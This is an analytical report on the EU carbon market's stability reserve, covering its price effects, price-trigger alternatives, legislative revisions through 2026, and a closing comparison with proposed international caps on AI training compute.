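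At the other extreme, Gerlagh and colleagues attribute the whole price rise up to 2019 to the reserve in their simulation. This result follows from how they chose the simulation's parameters, so it is not independent evidence.

The reserve raises the carbon price even without cancellation if companies plan only a limited number of years ahead. *Emissions trading with rolling horizons* (Quemin and Trotignon, 2021) models companies that plan this way and move their planning window forward each year. This model matched prices and banking between 2008 and 2017 better than one in which companies plan for the indefinite future. Companies with a limited window ignore allowances due back after it ends, so the price rises when the reserve withholds allowances and falls later, once their return is within the window.

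A good fit to ten years of data doesn't prove that companies reason like this, because a risk premium can produce similarly low prices. But the result makes it harder to rely on models that assume perfect foresight over several decades.

Statistical work on actual prices suggests that the reform contributed to their rise in 2018, though not always in a healthy way. Friedrich and colleagues (2019) found that explosive price growth began in March 2018, when the EU adopted the reform, and concluded that the reform had set off speculation.

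### Has the price become steadier?

Traders usually measure volatility as the standard deviation of daily percentage changes in the price. According to ESMA, this averaged 1.9% in 2023, 2.2% in 2024 and 1.5% in 2025. Deeney and colleagues found 3.3% for late 2007 to early 2014, before the reserve existed, so the price has been less volatile in recent years.

The comparison is rough, because ESMA averages a 20-day measure while the older figure covers the whole period at once. The same change in euros is also a larger percentage of a low price. A 3.3% movement at €5 is 17 cents, while a 1.5% movement at €74 is €1.11. A company that has to buy a million allowances therefore faces larger swings in its costs than it did a decade ago.

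Averages also hide weeks when the price moved sharply. *Understanding Carbon Trade Dynamics* (2025) found volatility clustering in weekly prices, meaning that large movements tend to follow other large ones. Between January and March 2026 the price fell by 29% and volatility reached a two-year high. S&P Global reported in February that investment funds were selling after politicians talked about reforming or delaying the carbon market. The funds' net bets on a rising price had shrunk by 12.3% in a week, to 82.4 million allowances.

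The reserve did not respond to the fall. Its intake for those months depended on emissions up to the end of 2024, so governments withheld about 23 million allowances a month before, during and after the fall. The reserve was not designed to react to a two-month slump and cannot do so, so it can steady the price only by making companies confident about supply years ahead.

There is some evidence that the reserve supported the carbon price in 2020. Maciejowski and Leonelli summarise a research review, *The market stability reserve in the EU emissions trading system* (Borghesi, Pahle and colleagues, 2023), as finding that the reserve supported the price during the pandemic by absorbing excess supply, but that it also shortens the time over which companies can usefully bank allowances and may amplify the effect of unexpected shocks. Auctions did not reflect the drop in emissions until September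 2021, but the price recovered from its March 2020 low within a few months. The support in 2020 must therefore have come mostly from traders who expected the reserve to absorb allowances later. Government rescue spending lifted other markets at the same time.

The reserve could do harm by shrinking the bank of saved allowances that companies draw on when demand jumps. If too few remain, the price has to rise far enough during a cold winter or gas shortage to cut emissions immediately.

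Regulation can also destabilize the carbon price. Terranova and colleagues (2025), whose study Maciejowski and Leonelli also review, looked for speculative bubbles between 2017 and 2022 and found seven, covering about 10% of trading days. They traced six to regulatory announcements. However, their method detects price growth that looks explosive, so it can mistake a justified reaction to a sudden change in future supply for a bubble.

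Maciejowski and Leonelli's own analysis covers 20 daily series, including carbon, fuels, shares and currencies, from 2013 to January 2025. The carbon price moves largely on its own in ordinary times, but when markets jump or crash together it becomes the series most closely linked to the others. Its links in ordinary times weakened after 2020, while those in extreme conditions persisted. The study does not test the reserve, but its results do not suggest that the carbon market has become insulated from crises elsewhere.

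### How the rule can push prices the wrong way

The reserve works well against a shock that has already changed emissions, such as a recession, but it responds in the wrong direction when companies expect a change that has not happened yet. *The European Union Emissions Trading System Market Stability Reserve* (Perino, Willner and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the conditions in which the reserve stabilises the market from those in which it destabilises it, mainly by the timing of the shock.

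The green paradox can also work in reverse. If companies learn that allowances will be scarce in ten years, they start saving them, which raises the price. The formula counts these savings as excess supply, so governments withhold more allowances and the price rises further.

The size of the error is easy to calculate in the two-period market used for the green paradox, with zero interest and cancellation of 80% of any addition to the bank. Assume that each €1 on the price cuts emissions by 10 million tonnes in each period, and write p for the rise in the price. Companies then learn that they will want to emit 100 million tonnes more in the second period. Under a fixed cap, total emissions can't change, so

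100 − 20p = 0, which gives p = €5.

With the reserve, companies bank 10p more in the first period and the EU cancels 8p, so

100 − 20p = −8p, which gives p = €8.33.

If the extra demand comes in the first period instead, the bank shrinks by 100 − 10p and the EU cancels 80% less of that amount:

100 − 20p = 0.8 × (100 − 10p), which gives p = €1.67.

The last column of the table shows a regulator who ignores the bank and sells 10 million more allowances in total for every €1 rise in the price.

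| 100 million tonnes of extra demand | Price rise, fixed cap (€) | Price rise, reserve (€) | Price rise, price-based supply (€) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 5.00 | 1.67 | 3.33 |
| Later, but known now | 5.00 | 8.33 | 3.33 |

The reserve dampens the immediate shock more than the price-based rule does, but it handles the expected shock worse than a fixed cap. The price-based rule dampens both shocks by the same amount, because the price rises in either case. These figures overstate the reserve's effect if companies don't look far ahead, or if the reserve has room to keep allowances instead of cancelling them.

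Something like this may have happened in 2021. The price rose from about €33 to €80 that year, partly because companies expected a tighter cap. From September, governments withheld allowances at a rate of about 379 million a year because the count at the end of 2020 still showed a surplus of nearly 1.6 billion. Much of that surplus was real and dated from before the reserve, so the intake was not simply an error, but it did remove supply during a steep price rise.

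#### Hedging looks like surplus

The count also treats an allowance that nobody needs the same as one that a power company needs for hedging. If companies hold 1,000 million allowances, the formula withholds 167 million and leaves 833 million. That is reasonable if power companies need only 700 million for hedging. If they need 950 million, they are 117 million short and have to bid against each other.

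Hedging and the official surplus can move in opposite directions. ESMA reports that companies outside the financial sector, including those with emissions to cover, held contracts to buy a net 315 million allowances for future delivery on an average day in 2024, and 368 million in 2025. Over the same year the official surplus fell by 125 million. The reserve reacts only to the surplus, even when demand for future delivery is growing and there are fewer allowances to back it. These contracts are an imperfect measure of hedging, because they include some trading for profit.

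The reserve's delay makes both problems worse. If expensive gas makes power companies burn more coal in the winter of 2026–2027, governments will keep withholding about 16 million allowances a month until the end of August 2027. A sudden price rise is likely to end, or do its damage, before the formula reflects it.

### The case for counting allowances

According to *A Stationary Mean-Field Model for Carbon Market Stability Reserve* (Aïd, Cannerozzi and Ferrari, 2026), the Commission's 2014 proposal defended a quantity trigger on the grounds that the surplus directly measures the imbalance between supply and demand, while output, fuel prices and the weather measure it only indirectly. The Commission based the surplus limits of 833 and 400 million allowances on consultation and market experience. It considered a release of 100 million allowances enough for a sudden increase in demand because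 that was about 5% of annual emissions.

The Commission left prices out of the reserve's design because it wanted the market to set them. In its 2012 report on the carbon market, it had warned that price-based measures would change the nature of a system built on quantities. Someone would have to decide on the right price, and the carbon price might then depend more on political decisions, or guesses about them, than on supply and demand.

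A count of emissions and allowances also has a practical advantage as a trigger, because it is harder to distort than a price. A speculative bubble can raise the price, and a price trigger would then sell extra allowances, permitting real emissions in response to temporary speculation.

Aïd and colleagues offer some support for the reserve's basic form. They calculated that the best rule for a regulator who wants to keep the bank small, steady and close to a target, while intervening as cheaply as possible, is a band with limits of the same order of magnitude as the EU's. The band's width depends mainly on how unpredictable demand is. Setting separate limits for booms and recessions hardly helped, since a single band came within 1.8% of the best rule in how often and how far the market ran short of allowances, and within 0.6% in the volume of intervention.

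But the regulator in this model sees the bank at every moment and acts at once, without the EU's delay of up to 20 months. The model also has no carbon price, so it shows that a band is a sensible way to steady the bank, but not whether steadying the bank also steadies the price. The two-period example suggests that it often doesn't.

Pahle and Quemin argue that small repairs won't fix the reserve. They consider it too complex, likely to create regulatory uncertainty and speculation, and badly suited to changes in other climate policies. They recommend that it respond to prices instead.

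Laboratory evidence suggests the same. Holt and Shobe (2016), in *Price and quantity collars for stabilizing emission allowance prices*, had people trade allowances for money in a simulated market. Some groups traded under a price collar, which sets a minimum and a maximum price, and others under a rule that adjusted supply to the number of banked allowances, as the EU's reserve does. Only the price collar steadied prices.

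Such an experiment can show how people behave when only the rule differs, which never happens in real markets. It is weaker evidence of how large the effects would be, because the participants traded for a few hours rather than decades, and the experimenters knew what range of prices would be sensible when they set the collar.

### How price triggers work elsewhere

The simplest price trigger is an auction floor, also called an auction reserve price. Suppose a government offers 10 million allowances with a floor of €20, and companies bid for only 6 million at that price or above. The government sells 6 million at €20 and keeps the other 4 million. Supply shrinks the same day, without the government having to count emissions.

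The table compares the rules in several markets. The Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative (RGGI) covers power stations in a group of north-eastern US states. ETS2, the EU's second carbon market, covers fuels used in buildings and road transport and starts in 2028.

| Market | When prices are low | When prices are high |
|---|---|---|
| California | Auction floor of $10 in 2012, rising by 5% a year plus inflation | Extra sales at $41.40 and $53.20, and a ceiling of $65 (2021 levels) |
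| RGGI | Auction floor, and up to 10% of supply withheld below $6 (2021 level) | Up to 10% more supply above $13 (2021 level) |
| United Kingdom | Auction floor of £22 at the market's launch in 2021 | The authorities may intervene after a sharp, lasting rise |
| EU ETS | None | 75 million allowances if the six-month average exceeds 2.4 times the average of the previous two years |
| ETS2 | None | 40 million allowances above €45, up to twice a year |

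The EU's existing carbon market therefore already has a price trigger, but it is set far above recent prices. The price averaged about €70 over 2024 and 2025, so it would have had to average more than €167 in the first half of 2026 to activate the trigger.

#### California's floor

California gives the best test of a price floor, because demand at its auctions collapsed in 2016. The state and its partner Quebec had a surplus of allowances, a lawsuit claimed that the auctions were an illegal tax, and nobody knew whether the market would continue after 2020. In May 2016 the joint auction sold about 11% of the current allowances on offer, but the auction price stayed at the floor of $12.73.

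Allowances traded a little below that level outside the auctions, because the floor applied only to sales by the government. But the price did not collapse as it had in Europe in April 2013. Demand returned in 2017 after a court upheld the auctions and the legislature extended the programme.

California gradually puts unsold allowances back on sale once two auctions in a row have cleared above the floor. It moves any that stay unsold for two years into reserves, which it sells from at high prices. The floor thus removes allowances in a slump and makes them available in a shortage, as the EU wanted its own reserve to do.

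#### RGGI's two reserves

A low price floor achieves little, as RGGI's early years show. Between 2010 and 2012, its auctions cleared at the minimum price of about $1.90, and many allowances went unsold. The floor kept the price above zero but gave power companies almost no reason to cut emissions. The states solved the problem by renegotiating the cap, which they lowered by 45% from 2014.

They also created a cost containment reserve, which releases extra allowances when the price is high. It sold out in March 2014, September 2015 and March 2024. In the 2024 sale, the trigger price was $15.92, the auction cleared at $16, and the whole year's reserve of about 8 million allowances was sold. By that September the price had reached $25.75, more than 60% above the trigger. A limited reserve slows a price rise only until it runs out, whatever triggers its release.

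The second reserve, for low prices, works like a softer floor. When the price falls below its trigger, participating states permanently withhold up to 10% of their allowances. The reserve started in 2021, but prices have stayed well above the trigger, so it has no track record. In 2025 the states agreed to drop it from 2027 and to raise the ordinary auction floor.

#### The British floor

The UK's floor of £22 has not been tested either. The carbon price there fell from more than £80 in 2022 to around £35 in early 2024, which was still well above the floor, so a company that had invested in cleaner equipment based on the 2022 price got no protection.

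The British rule for high prices failed differently, because it only obliges the authorities to consider acting. Prices met its conditions in December 2021 and January 2022, and both times the authorities decided not to act. A discretionary trigger like this gives companies little certainty about supply.

### The price trigger in ETS2

The EU has gone further with price triggers in ETS2 because drivers and households will pay the cost directly. In June 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed to double, from 20 to 40 million, the number of allowances released when the price exceeds €45, as Delépine reports in *European Parliament and EU Council reach provisional agreement on market stability reserve*. The €45 is in 2020 prices, so the trigger rises with inflation. According to Brussels Signal's *Council and Parliament strike deal on ETS2 market stability reserve* (2026), the release can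 now happen twice a year, for a total of up to 80 million allowances, four times the previous maximum.

ETS2 has a quantity rule as well. The compromise text that the European Commission's proposal led to adds a sliding release when the market's surplus is between 210 and 260 million allowances:

release = 100 million − 2 × (surplus − 210 million).

The reserve releases 50 million allowances when the surplus is 235 million and none when it is 260 million. This gradual reduction avoids a jump like the one the older reserve still has at 400 million.

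The price can rise above €45 even with the maximum price-triggered release. ETS2 will issue roughly a billion allowances a year, and that release adds about 8%. If demand exceeds supply by more than that, the price keeps rising. The reserve starts with 600 million allowances, enough for seven and a half years of maximum releases if the quantity rule uses none. The June agreement keeps these allowances valid after 2030, when they would otherwise have expired. It also calls for the Commission to consider whether the price measure should continue after 2029.

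### Could the EU adopt a price floor?

A floor would have made a large difference in 2013. Suppose the EU had refused to auction any allowance below €20. Traders were paying €3 to €8 for most of the next five years, so the auctions would have sold nothing until the price rose. Governments have auctioned about 675 million allowances a year on average since 2013. Without any sales, and if nothing else changed, a surplus of 2,000 million would have fallen to 833 million in

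(2,000 − 833) ÷ 675 = 1.7 years.

The reserve would need more than three years to do this at an intake rate of 24%, and legislators did not start it until 2019. In practice, the auctions would probably have reopened sooner, because companies would have expected the shortage and paid €20.

The same floor would have no effect in 2026. Rising by 5% a year, it would be about €38 before inflation, well below the March low of €64. A floor protects against a collapse. To smooth movements between €60 and €90, a regulator would need several price steps or a much higher minimum.

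The main legal objection to a price floor is that it resembles a tax. The EU normally passes environmental laws by majority, but its treaty requires all member states to agree to measures that are "primarily of a fiscal nature". In 2011 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that including airlines in the carbon market was not a tax on fuel, partly because the law set no rate in advance. Opponents of a floor can argue that a minimum price would set a rate in advance.

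Supporters of a floor reply that companies don't have to buy at auction. They can use banked or free allowances, or buy from other companies below the floor. The government also has no guaranteed revenue, because it sells less when the floor binds. Fischer and colleagues made a detailed case of this kind in *The Legal and Economic Case for an Auction Reserve Price in the EU Emissions Trading System*.

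Recent rulings help those who argue that a minimum carbon price would not need unanimity. On 12 November 2026 the Court dismissed seven Polish challenges to EU climate laws, including the law that created ETS2, according to *Průmysl dostane více emisních povolenek zdarma* in the Czech newsletter Dekarbo update. Poland had argued that the measures needed unanimity because they were essentially fiscal or interfered heavily with its choice of energy sources. The ETS2 law already contained the €45 trigger, but that trigger lowers the allowance price, and the Court has not ruled on a minimum price.

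The political objections are harder to answer. Countries that rely on coal would want a low floor or none, and a floor low enough for everyone to accept might be as weak as RGGI's was. Governments could also fight over its level at every review. Supporters of a price trigger can point out that the reserve's intake rate and thresholds are political choices too, and that regulatory news already drives much of the speculation in the market. With a trigger set in euros, investors would at least know what the rule is meant to achieve.

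The political mood in 2026 is against a price floor. Governments worry about industry's costs, and the measures they have accepted all restrain high prices. The Commission's July proposal adds no price criteria to the reserve, according to the consultancy Enerdata.

Linking the EU and UK carbon markets may reopen the question of a price trigger. Dekarbo update's *Reforma emisních povolenek se komplikuje* reports that on 20 November the EU and the UK announced they had finished negotiating the link, which is to start on 1 January 2028. Companies could then use either side's allowances, and the two prices would converge. If the UK kept its price floor and the joint price fell below it, British auctions would stop while EU auctions continued. The British market is less than a tenth the size of the EU's, so withholding British allowances alone would barely support the price. The UK would lose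 auction revenue, and companies on both sides would buy EU allowances instead.

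## How often have legislators rewritten the automatic rule?

Legislators first changed the reserve's rule in 2018, before the reserve had withheld any allowances, and changed it twice more in 2023. In 2026 the Parliament and the Council agreed to change it again. Legislators also passed a separate law in 2023 that added auctions but didn't change the rule. Between these laws, the formula set the yearly intake without a vote.

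| Law | Proposed | Signed | Months taken | Effect on the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision 2015/1814 | January 2014 | October 2015 | 20 | Creates it, with an intake rate of 12% |
| Directive 2018/410 | July 2015 | March 2018 | 32 | Doubles the rate until 2023, adds cancellation |
| Regulation 2023/435 | May 2022 | February 2023 | 9 | None, but adds auctions worth €20 billion |
| Decision 2023/852 | July 2021 | April 2023 | 21 | Keeps the rate at 24% until 2030 |
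| Directive 2023/959 | July 2021 | May 2023 | 22 | Smooths the intake, fixes the cancellation threshold at 400 million |
| Amendment of 2026 | April 2026 | Pending in late November | 8 so far | Raises that threshold to 700 million |

### Changes before the reserve had started

The Commission wanted the reserve to start in 2021, with the next trading period. Poland and several other governments also wanted 2021, but the Parliament wanted an earlier start. In May 2015 the negotiators settled on January 2019, and the Parliament approved the deal that July by 495 votes to 158, with 49 abstentions.

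Poland challenged the law in the EU's Court of Justice. It argued, among other things, that the earlier start breached companies' legitimate expectation that the rules would stay the same until 2020. The Court dismissed the case in June 2018. Companies therefore can't rely on the courts to keep the reserve's numbers in place, and their main protection is that a new law is hard to pass.

A week after the Parliament's vote in July 2015, the Commission proposed the next reform of the carbon market, which did not change the reserve's numbers. The Parliament and the Council both wanted a faster intake, because allowances cost only about €5 and the original rate of 12% would have taken many years to clear the surplus. The Council also added the cancellation rule. The Parliament approved the result in February 2018 by 535 votes to 104, with 39 abstentions. When the reserve began operating in January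 2019, its intake rate was 24%, double the rate in its founding law.

The 2018 reform doubled the rate only through 2023, after which it would drop back to 12% unless legislators passed another law. That made another negotiation almost certain.

### Extra auctions for REPowerEU

In May 2022, three months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Commission proposed selling allowances from the reserve to raise €20 billion for REPowerEU, the EU's plan to stop depending on Russian energy. Under the automatic rule, the reserve would have released none, because the surplus was far above the 400 million threshold. The Parliament and the Council kept the €20 billion but took most of the allowances from elsewhere, by bringing forward national auctions and sales for the Innovation Fund, which finances clean technology. This increased sales in the short term and reduced them later, the reverse of backloading.

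The law set a target in euros, so the number of allowances depended on the price. Of the €20 billion, €8 billion was to come from the national auctions and €12 billion from the Innovation Fund's allowances. Breilean and Gupte (2026), journalists at S&P Global, report that the national part reached its target on 22 June 2026, after sales of 111,455,000 allowances. The average price was therefore

€8 billion ÷ 111.455 million = €71.78.

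At that price, raising the full €20 billion requires selling about 279 million allowances, roughly what the reserve withholds in a year. It would have required 400 million at €50 and 200 million at €100. A revenue target therefore adds the most supply when the price is low, which is the opposite of what a price floor does.

The sales had to stop as soon as they reached the target. On the same day, the exchange EEX cut its daily EU auctions from 3.20 million to 2.82 million allowances. According to Breilean and Gupte, the Commission expected the Innovation Fund's part to finish in mid-July, before the final deadline of 31 August.

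REPowerEU did not change the reserve's formula, but for more than three years governments withheld allowances under one law while selling extra ones under another. Anyone forecasting supply therefore had to track both laws.

### The two acts of 2023

The other two 2023 laws came from the package the Commission proposed in July 2021, after the EU adopted a stricter 2030 climate target. The decision signed in April stopped the intake rate from dropping back to 12%. The directive signed in May removed the jump at 833 million allowances and replaced the moving cancellation threshold with a fixed one. The Parliament approved the directive by 413 votes to 167, with 57 abstentions.

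The directive also tightened the cap to cut the system's emissions by 62% from 2005 levels by 2030, according to the European Parliament's *EU Emissions Trading System and market stability reserve*, an official summary of the 2026 review. Legislators agreed the reserve's numbers as part of a much larger deal, as they had in 2018.

### How unlimited became 700 million

The 2026 change began when Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised action at the March summit of EU leaders and the Commission followed on 1 April with a proposal to stop cancelling allowances, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU reinforces the stability and predictability of its carbon market*. The Commission was already preparing its wider review of the carbon market, published on 17 July, but did not want to wait for it. The European Parliament's summary of the April proposal, *Market stability reserve for the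 EU Emissions Trading System (EU ETS)*, explains that earlier adoption would save more allowances from cancellation.

On 2 June, a senior Commission official urged the Parliament to decide quickly (Carbon Pulse, *Senior EU Commission official urges Parliament to swiftly adopt ETS market stability*, 2026). Three days later, Carbon Market Watch asked legislators to reject the plan, warning that it would "neutralise" the reserve's core function (Carbon Pulse, *Axing MSR ‘invalidation clause’ risks new oversupply shock in EU carbon market*, 2026).

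| Date in 2026 | Step | Cancellation threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April | Commission's proposal | None, because cancellation ends |
| 15 September | Parliament's position (367 for, 240 against, 59 abstentions) | 650 million from 1 February 2027 |
| 23 September | Council's negotiating mandate | Cancellation suspended until the end of 2030, then 800 million |
| 20 October | Provisional deal | 700 million once in force |
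| 24 November | Parliament approves the deal (403 for, 78 against, 146 abstentions) | 700 million once in force |

The Parliament's environment committee had already backed 650 million, starting in March 2027, according to MLex's *European Parliament environment committee backs expanded carbon market reserve* (2026). The two institutions agreed less than four weeks after the Council had its mandate. The final level is closer to the Parliament's 650 million than to the Council's 800 million, and cancellation continues without a pause. But the timing favours the Council, because the new threshold applies as soon as the law is in force, while the Parliament's version would have started after the January 2027 cancellation.

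Opposition fell sharply between the Parliament's two votes, but many opponents seem to have switched to abstaining. Votemap's *A higher threshold for cancelling allowances in the ETS reserve*, a machine-written page based on the Parliament's voting data, breaks down the November vote by political group. The centre-right, the Socialists, the liberals and the Greens cast 366 of the 403 votes in favour, and none of their members voted against. Of the 146 abstentions, 63 came from the European Conservatives and Reformists, a group to the right of the centre-right.

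Some of those who abstained wanted a bigger change. The Czech conservative Alexandr Vondra said his party abstained because the Commission's original proposal was better, according to Respekt's *Europoslanci schválili úpravu systému povolenek ETS*. Markéta Gregorová of the Czech Pirates voted in favour, although she would have preferred stricter cancellation. Ondřej Knotek, who also voted in favour, called the deal a small cosmetic change and expected no large immediate effect on prices.

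The deal was not yet law when the Parliament voted, because the Council still had to adopt it. According to Votemap, the Council's representative had promised in a letter of 28 October to endorse the Parliament's text, so a refusal is unlikely. No news report of the Council's adoption or of publication had appeared by 4 December.

The law still needs one vote, but the timing matters more, because the EU has to publish it by 29 December to stop the cancellation on 1 January 2027. At the October price of €88.86, the 247 million allowances at stake are worth about €22 billion, although selling that many at once would lower the price.

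The 700 million threshold may be short-lived, because a yearly reduction is on the agenda for the wider reform, according to Novak in *EP schválil dohodu o posilnení trhovej stabilizačnej rezervy ETS*. The institutions hope to finish that reform in early 2027. The first cancellation under the new threshold isn't due until January 2028, so legislators could change the number before then.

The wider reform was still being negotiated at the end of November. Ireland, which chaired the Council's meetings, sent governments a compromise text on 29 November, and environment ministers were to discuss it from 11 December. Європейська правда's *У ЄС планують у грудні досягти згоди щодо викидів вуглецю* (2026) reports that the deadline for industry to reach zero emissions was still undecided. Poland, Hungary, Slovakia and the Czech Republic wanted to delay ETS2, the second carbon market, which covers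 heating fuel, until 2030, while eight other governments wanted it to start on time in 2028, according to Adnkronos. Some diplomats thought that Germany's chancellor had kept this dispute out of the talks on the older market, but others doubted that the four countries would give way. The dispute could therefore delay the reserve's new intake rate.

Legislators have also rewritten ETS2's own reserve, more than a year before that market opens. Parliament approved the changes in September by 467 votes to 158, with 41 abstentions, and ministers signed them off on 9 October (The Brussels Times, *EU reshapes carbon market rules with stricter controls ahead of 2028 launch*, 2026).

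### What ran without a vote

Neither the Parliament nor the Council has voted on how many allowances the reserve takes in each year, because a formula sets the amount. Under that formula, governments withheld more than 2 billion allowances between 2019 and the end of 2025, through a pandemic, an energy crisis and a war. The Parliament had to vote four times on backloading, which postponed the sale of 900 million allowances, and the measure almost failed.

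The difference is mainly due to who has to win a vote. If the EU had to approve each year's intake, opponents would only have to block approval. Under the reserve's rule, the intake happens unless opponents pass a law to stop it. Such a law needs a Commission proposal, a majority in the Parliament and a qualified majority in the Council, which normally means 55% of the member states representing 65% of the EU's population. A large minority of governments can therefore keep the rule in place.

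This advantage was visible in 2026. The Commission wanted to end cancellation altogether, but if negotiations failed, the old rule would cancel another 247 million allowances in January. The deadline therefore put pressure on opponents of cancellation but not on its supporters. That probably helped the Parliament keep the mechanism, though the Council's own position also brought cancellation back after 2030.

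The intake rate, the thresholds and the existence of cancellation have all depended on politics. Leaving the law unchanged doesn't always lead to tighter supply. In 2023, supporters of a 24% rate needed a new law to keep it, because the rate would otherwise have halved.

### Did the rule do it, or the votes?

Given the history of backloading, the reserve plausibly removed billions of allowances that a series of yearly votes would not have removed, but it would have achieved much less under the formula that legislators wrote in 2015. The count at the end of 2020 led to an annual intake of about 379 million allowances at the 24% rate, compared with 189 million at the original 12%. The 2015 law also had no provision for cancellation, so the more than 3 billion allowances that the EU has cancelled since 2023 all depended on the 2018 vote.

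Both the formula and the later votes therefore contributed to the result. Legislators had to agree on the stricter numbers once, when political conditions were right, and the formula then applied them every year, including years when a new majority might have been hard to find.

A less favourable reading is that the reserve only moved the bargaining from the cap to the reserve's parameters. The 2026 talks support this reading, as one institution asked for 650 million, another asked for 800 million, and they settled on 700 million. According to a legal analysis published by Mondaq, the reserve began as a mechanism for removing a surplus but now also serves industrial competitiveness, energy security and geopolitical resilience. These added purposes give legislators more reasons to change the parameters.

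Yet legislators have kept bargaining over the cap as well as the reserve, and most of the allowances at stake still depend on the cap. The reforms of 2018 and 2023 both made the cap fall faster, and under current law its yearly decline reaches 4.4% from 2028. The Commission now proposes 3.7% for 2031–2035 and 1.7% from 2036, according to ICAP. Graichen and colleagues estimated that this slower decline would add 1.6 billion allowances by 2040, more than five times the 300 million that the higher cancellation threshold can save.

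The reserve did replace one kind of negotiation, the emergency vote to withhold allowances because of a recession. The EU has not needed such a vote since 2019, although the pandemic could easily have led to one.

### Why companies might doubt the rule

Economists call the underlying problem time inconsistency, after an argument Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott made in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government may announce a strict policy to influence what people do, then have good reason to relax it once they have done it. In a carbon market, legislators want companies to expect high prices so that they build cleaner plants, but once the plants exist, high prices mostly bring complaints. Companies can foresee the policy being relaxed, so they invest less.

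In an invented example, a steelmaker is considering a cleaner furnace that pays for itself if the average carbon price over its lifetime is at least €70. Under the current law the average would be €80, but if legislators relax the law it would be €40. If the steelmaker thinks the probability of that is q, the price it expects is

80 − 40q.

This is at least €70 only if q is 25% or less, so a one-in-three chance of relaxation would stop the investment, even though it would be worthwhile under current law. A risk-averse company would invest only if the chance of relaxation were lower still.

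Writing a rule into law helps only if the law is hard to change. In *Credible Carbon Policy* (2003), Dieter Helm, Cameron Hepburn and Richard Mash argued for giving an independent agency a role in carbon policy, much as governments let central banks set interest rates. The EU's arrangement is weaker because the Commission only calculates the adjustments, while the institutions that find high prices politically painful still control every number in the formula.

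Whether frequent changes to a rule make companies doubt it depends partly on the direction of the changes. The reforms of 2018 and 2023 tightened supply. In *EU carbon prices signal high policy credibility and farsighted actors* (2024), Joanna Sitarz, Michael Pahle and colleagues ask why the carbon price rose tenfold between 2017 and 2021. Their model best explains the low prices before the reforms if companies are short-sighted, but it can explain the high prices afterwards only if companies look far ahead. They conclude that the reforms convinced companies that the EU was serious about its long-term targets. They also simulate a crisis in which companies lose this confidence and become short-sighted again, which could make the price collapse.

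This evidence is indirect because the study infers companies' beliefs from how well a model fits the price. Gas prices and speculation also affected the market in those years. Still, the result is consistent with Koch and colleagues' finding that prices fell during the backloading period on news that suggested weak political support.

Most changes made or proposed since 2022 would instead loosen supply. REPowerEU brought supply forward, and the 2026 proposals would cancel fewer allowances and slow the cap's decline. The news aggregator AllMind reports that the Climate Group and more than 100 companies and investors warned that ending cancellation could lower the long-term carbon price and make investment less certain. Companies that have already paid for clean technology have an interest in a high price, but a credible rule is also supposed to influence those companies' decisions.

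Legislators have a reasonable case for adjusting the rule. In early 2026 some politicians wanted to suspend the entire carbon market, and a rule that legislators could not adjust might have strengthened that demand. Peter Liese, the German MEP in charge of the wider reform, has warned that the system could be weakened if it isn't adjusted, according to Tin Tức's *EU tiến gần thỏa thuận cải tổ thị trường carbon*. If a modest concession on cancellation protects the cap, companies may have more reason to trust the system. This argument would be harder to make if the July package then also loosened the cap.

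### What review clauses do

Legislators planned for several of these changes from the start. The 2015 decision requires the Commission to review the reserve within three years of its launch and every five years after that, paying particular attention to the intake rate, the upper threshold and the size of releases. The proposals of July 2021 and July 2026 both fit this timetable.

A review clause is useful because legislators had to choose the numbers before seeing the reserve work. The jump at 833 million allowances and the omission of aviation from the count were faults that would have remained if nobody could amend the rule. A fixed timetable also lets companies know when the numbers are likely to change, so in principle they can treat the rule as settled between reviews.

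Repeated reviews give companies less reason to trust the formula beyond the next one, yet a power station or steel furnace lasts for decades, through several reviews. Each review also gives every interest group a date to prepare for and the Commission an occasion to reopen other parts of the system. Європейська правда describes the law, after many piecemeal reforms, as unwieldy and hundreds of pages long.

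The review timetable did not hold in 2026 either. On 1 April, the Commission proposed ending cancellation, 15 weeks before it published the scheduled review. It acted early because the next cancellation was approaching, but that date had been in the law for years. If legislators can change the rule between reviews when the price is politically inconvenient, companies have little assurance that it will stay the same until the next review.

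A review can constrain legislators more if the law states in advance what will follow. ICAP reports that the July proposal contains such a clause. By January 2033 the Commission would have to report on whether the EU can buy enough good international carbon credits at a reasonable cost. If it can't, the cap would decline by 2.7% a year from 2036 instead of 1.7%. Companies could plan for both outcomes, but they would have to guess how the Commission will judge the credits and whether legislators will change the clause before then.

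## What would a surplus be under an AI compute cap?

In the EU carbon market, the surplus is the stock of unused allowances that companies can still use. Most proposals for capping AI compute would create no such stock, because they limit each training run rather than a yearly total. A compute cap could still stop constraining developers, mainly because they keep learning to build equally capable models with less compute.

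### What the proposals count

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. The coalition would limit the FLOP used in a single training run, the computation that creates or modifies a model.

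| FLOP in one training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Inspectors must approve the run and may monitor it |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These limits would bind leading developers immediately. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10²⁴. Developers could keep running their existing models (inference) with no limit on the total, but they would have to keep any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored facility. The H100 is an Nvidia data-centre chip, and 16 cost about $500,000 in 2025. The coalition could also cap annual production of AI chips, though the draft gives no figure.

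The draft lets the head of the coalition's technical body change the FLOP limits immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the coalition's council approves it. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and each has a veto, so both governments must agree to each lasting reduction. The technical body can also test newly trained models to check whether the limits are still low enough. The parties review the agreement every three years.

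In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes a much higher limit but counts more of the compute behind each model. He argues that governments should keep AI from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would do this mainly with a hard cap on the compute that goes into a neural network and a limit on the speed of inference. In the appendices, he suggests limits of 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for inference.

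Aguirre's training total includes data preparation. If another AI produced the training data, the total also includes the compute behind that AI, back to the point where a human significantly changed the material. Suppose a developer spends 6×10²⁶ FLOP on one model and 5×10²⁶ on a second model that learns from the first one's output. The second model's total is 1.1×10²⁷, which exceeds the limit even though neither run does by itself.

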